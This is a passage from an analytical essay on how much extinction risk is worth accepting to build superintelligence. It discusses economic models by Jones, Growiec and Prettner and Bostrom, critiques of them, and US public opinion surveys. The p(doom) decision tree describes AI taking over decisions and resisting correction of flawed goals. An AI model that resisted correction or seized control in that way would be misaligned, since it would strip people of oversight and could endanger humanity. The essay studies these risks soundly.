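| Extinction without successors | Poor: the world loses all future pleasure, though also all future pain | Poor: hopes for descendants and lasting projects fail | Very poor: nobody is left to achieve anything | Terrible if people die early, roughly neutral if they only stop having children |

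Some of these ratings are easy to dispute. Enhancement gets the top mark from perfectionists only if posthuman excellences count as human ones, which Agar would deny. The desire column is unreliable if machines can change what people want, because an AI could satisfy everyone by making them want whatever they already had. Many philosophers would count only the desires people would keep if they understood their situation, and comfortable dependence might do worse by that standard.

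Simple living does badly by existing people mainly because of medicine, so an enclave that used outside hospitals would deserve a better mark.

In the table, enhancement has no bad entries, and leisure under AI care has none worse than fair. But both depend on very advanced technology, and superintelligence is the most likely way to get it soon. The table leaves out the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone first.

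### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it. Jones shows that they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is initially worth roughly six years of consumption to them.

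How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ measures how fast the returns to consumption diminish. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. People should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start for either value of γ, because the growth rate is then only five times the risk.

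Setting today's consumption at 1 and γ at 2 shows why γ matters so much. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich and 6.9 for someone ten times as rich, and can never exceed 7. Someone living comfortably at today's level would therefore lose 6 units from extinction but gain at most 1 from greater wealth. Jones notes that poor people would be willing to take larger risks because they get more out of each extra dollar.

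In his second model, launching AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10 per cent | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10 per cent and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
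| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make people accept more risk because an extra year doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. In Jones's model, a year of life at 150 is as good as one at 50, apart from his discounting of the future. Without discounting, someone who could double her lifespan might accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death and still expect as many years as before. Jones's discounting reduces that to 25 per cent, and faster growth adds the other few points.

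Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add more ways for things to go wrong. Their decision tree has four questions:

1. Does AI arrive that can do all economically valuable work?
2. Does it take over the important decisions?
3. Do its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start?
4. If not, will it resist correction when people later discover a mistake in its goals?

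Doom follows if the answers to the first three questions are all yes, or if the first two are yes, the third is no and the fourth is yes. Someone who gives each question a 50 per cent chance of a yes should put the risk of doom at about 19 per cent. Doom could come about in several ways. The AI might not care about people at all, or its goals might omit something vital, such as oxygen, or include something lethal. It might ignore the mounting side effects of growth. It might also stop working long after people had forgotten how to manage without it.

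Growiec and Prettner then ask what a benevolent planner would accept. Their utility function is close to Jones's:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1−θ)

Here θ serves the same purpose as γ, and survival requires a consumption level C of at least 1. In the main case, θ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, and an AI takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would go ahead only if it were at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never go ahead. The limit on immediate risk is very sensitive to θ, rising to 45 per cent when θ is 1 and falling to about 0.001 per cent when it is 2.

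The acceptable risk of 0.28 per cent is probably too strict. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum for survival. At that level they already have more than 99 per cent of the utility that any amount of wealth could give them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure of six years is much more believable, because economists infer it from real choices, such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. Using his figure in Growiec and Prettner's main case, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable risk to about 16 per cent. The acceptable risk therefore depends on the value of a year of life as well as on how fast returns diminish.

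Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. At 30 per cent growth, consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years, so this sacrifice amounts to getting rich about seven years later. To remove a 1 per cent immediate risk, together with a 1 per cent risk of doom 50 years later, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption, which amounts to roughly a year's delay. The world spends far less than that on AI safety, and their conclusion that it spends much too little seems sound even if their exact figures are not.

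These models are less useful for comparing the futures in which people survive. In Growiec and Prettner's tree, growth explodes only if AI takes over, because human decisions would slow it down. Their best outcome is therefore life under AI care, which they value only for its consumption. A perfectionist who thought such a life only fairly good would accept less risk to reach it than they calculate.

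### A thousand years or nothing

Suppose Nadia has 40 years left to live and is offered a gamble. If she wins, she lives another 1,000 years in good health, and if she loses, she dies immediately. If every year counts equally, she breaks even with a 4 per cent chance of winning, because 4 per cent of 1,000 years is 40 years. On that assumption, she should accept even if she has a 95 per cent chance of dying immediately.

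Few people would, and the table shows which assumptions could justify refusing.

| Assumption | Lowest chance of success worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 4% |
| The value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74 | 9% |
| The value of a life rises with the square root of its length | 20% |
| Each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before | 70% |
| Everyone takes the gamble together, future people count, and humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years | 91% |
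| The same, but humanity would otherwise last a million years | 99.9% |

If value grows with the square root of duration, 1,000 years are worth five times as much as 40 years instead of 25 times. Discounting by 3 per cent a year has a much larger effect, because it makes anything more than about a century away nearly worthless.

Counting future generations changes the answer because they would never exist if the gamble failed. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years at its present size. Refusing the gamble then secures 10,000 years of human life for each person alive today, nearly all of it lived by people not yet born. Winning adds 960 years to that total and losing reduces it to zero, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least 10,000/10,960, or 91 per cent.

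This assumes that only people alive today get longer lives. If later generations also lived longer, and as many children were born each year as before, more people would be alive at any time. In one of Jones's examples, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, which would justify up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction even with future people counted in full. That result depends on the planet having room for the larger population, and on the view that extra people make the world better.

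### Whether to wait

Nadia might do better to wait if the gamble is getting safer. Suppose she has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which also gives her 40 years on average, and the gamble's risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level every year. At first, waiting a year raises her chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, which easily outweighs the 2.5 per cent chance of dying first. As the risk falls, each further year gains her less. She should accept after about nine and a half years, when the risk is down to 18 per cent, although there is a one-in-five chance that she will die before then.

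Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to everyone alive. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky heart operation than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

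The best time to launch depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first figure in each cell weights all years equally, and the second discounts them by 3 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
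| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11 years | 14 years / 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research progresses fast, and often pointless if it progresses very slowly. Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after a company has a system it could launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly, then pausing, often for a few months or years, before using it widely. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

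People would disagree about the launch date even if they agreed about the risk. A sick eighty-year-old might not survive a ten-year wait, whereas a healthy teenager very probably would. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and he thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

The Swedish writer Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. One good reason to resist it is that the calculation depends only on the average number of years people have left. By that measure, deliberately killing 95 per cent of people so that the other 5 per cent could live for 1,000 years would be an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 50. Almost everyone would call that a monstrous crime. Someone could accept a risk that everybody shares and still refuse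 to sacrifice most people for the rest, but she would need reasons beyond life expectancy.

The calculation also leaves out other things people want. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant mentions that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply is that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. That seems right, but nothing similar offsets the wish for the world to continue. Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the effect on future generations for later work. Including future generations could easily reverse his conclusion, by the arithmetic of Nadia's gamble.

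Bostrom's case for speed also depends on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. If ordinary medicine, or the specialised AI tools that Aguirre would allow, found a way to slow ageing first, far fewer people would die during the wait, and Bostrom agrees that the best delay would then be longer. He also allows that each year after a successful launch could be better than a year now, but a person who expected life under AI control to be worse than her present one would value those years less and want better odds of survival.

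### What the public says it wants

Ordinary people may have little say in the decision. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make it, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked visitors to its website to choose among Tegmark's twelve scenarios and displayed a running count of their preferences. Anyone could take part, and many visitors presumably came because they had heard about his book, so the count is poor evidence of what the public wants.

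The institute's later poll of 2,000 American adults, from September and October 2025, is more informative. In it, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who would reject any, and the institute campaigns for limits on AI. But a majority that large is hard to explain by wording alone. If people meant "proven safe" literally, they would accept far less risk than Bostrom's calculation allows.

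Americans have also been wary of enhancement. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Fifty-six per cent said widespread use of the chips would be a bad idea for society, and 13 per cent said it would be a good idea. About one in five said they would want a chip themselves. The survey took place before most people had used a chatbot, and people who feared losing their jobs to AI might answer differently.

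Since the 1970s, the General Social Survey has asked American workers whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives. About seven in ten usually say yes, which fits the behaviour of the Swedish lottery winners. Both findings are weak evidence about a world in which nobody's work is needed.

A 2013 Pew survey of 2,012 American adults poses the biggest problem for the argument that longer lives justify large risks. Only 38 per cent said they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, while 56 per cent said they would not. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. If Nadia wanted to live only to 90, the 1,000 years would be worth just 50 to her, and she would need an 80 per cent chance of success to accept. She might well want more years, though, if she still felt young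 at 89.
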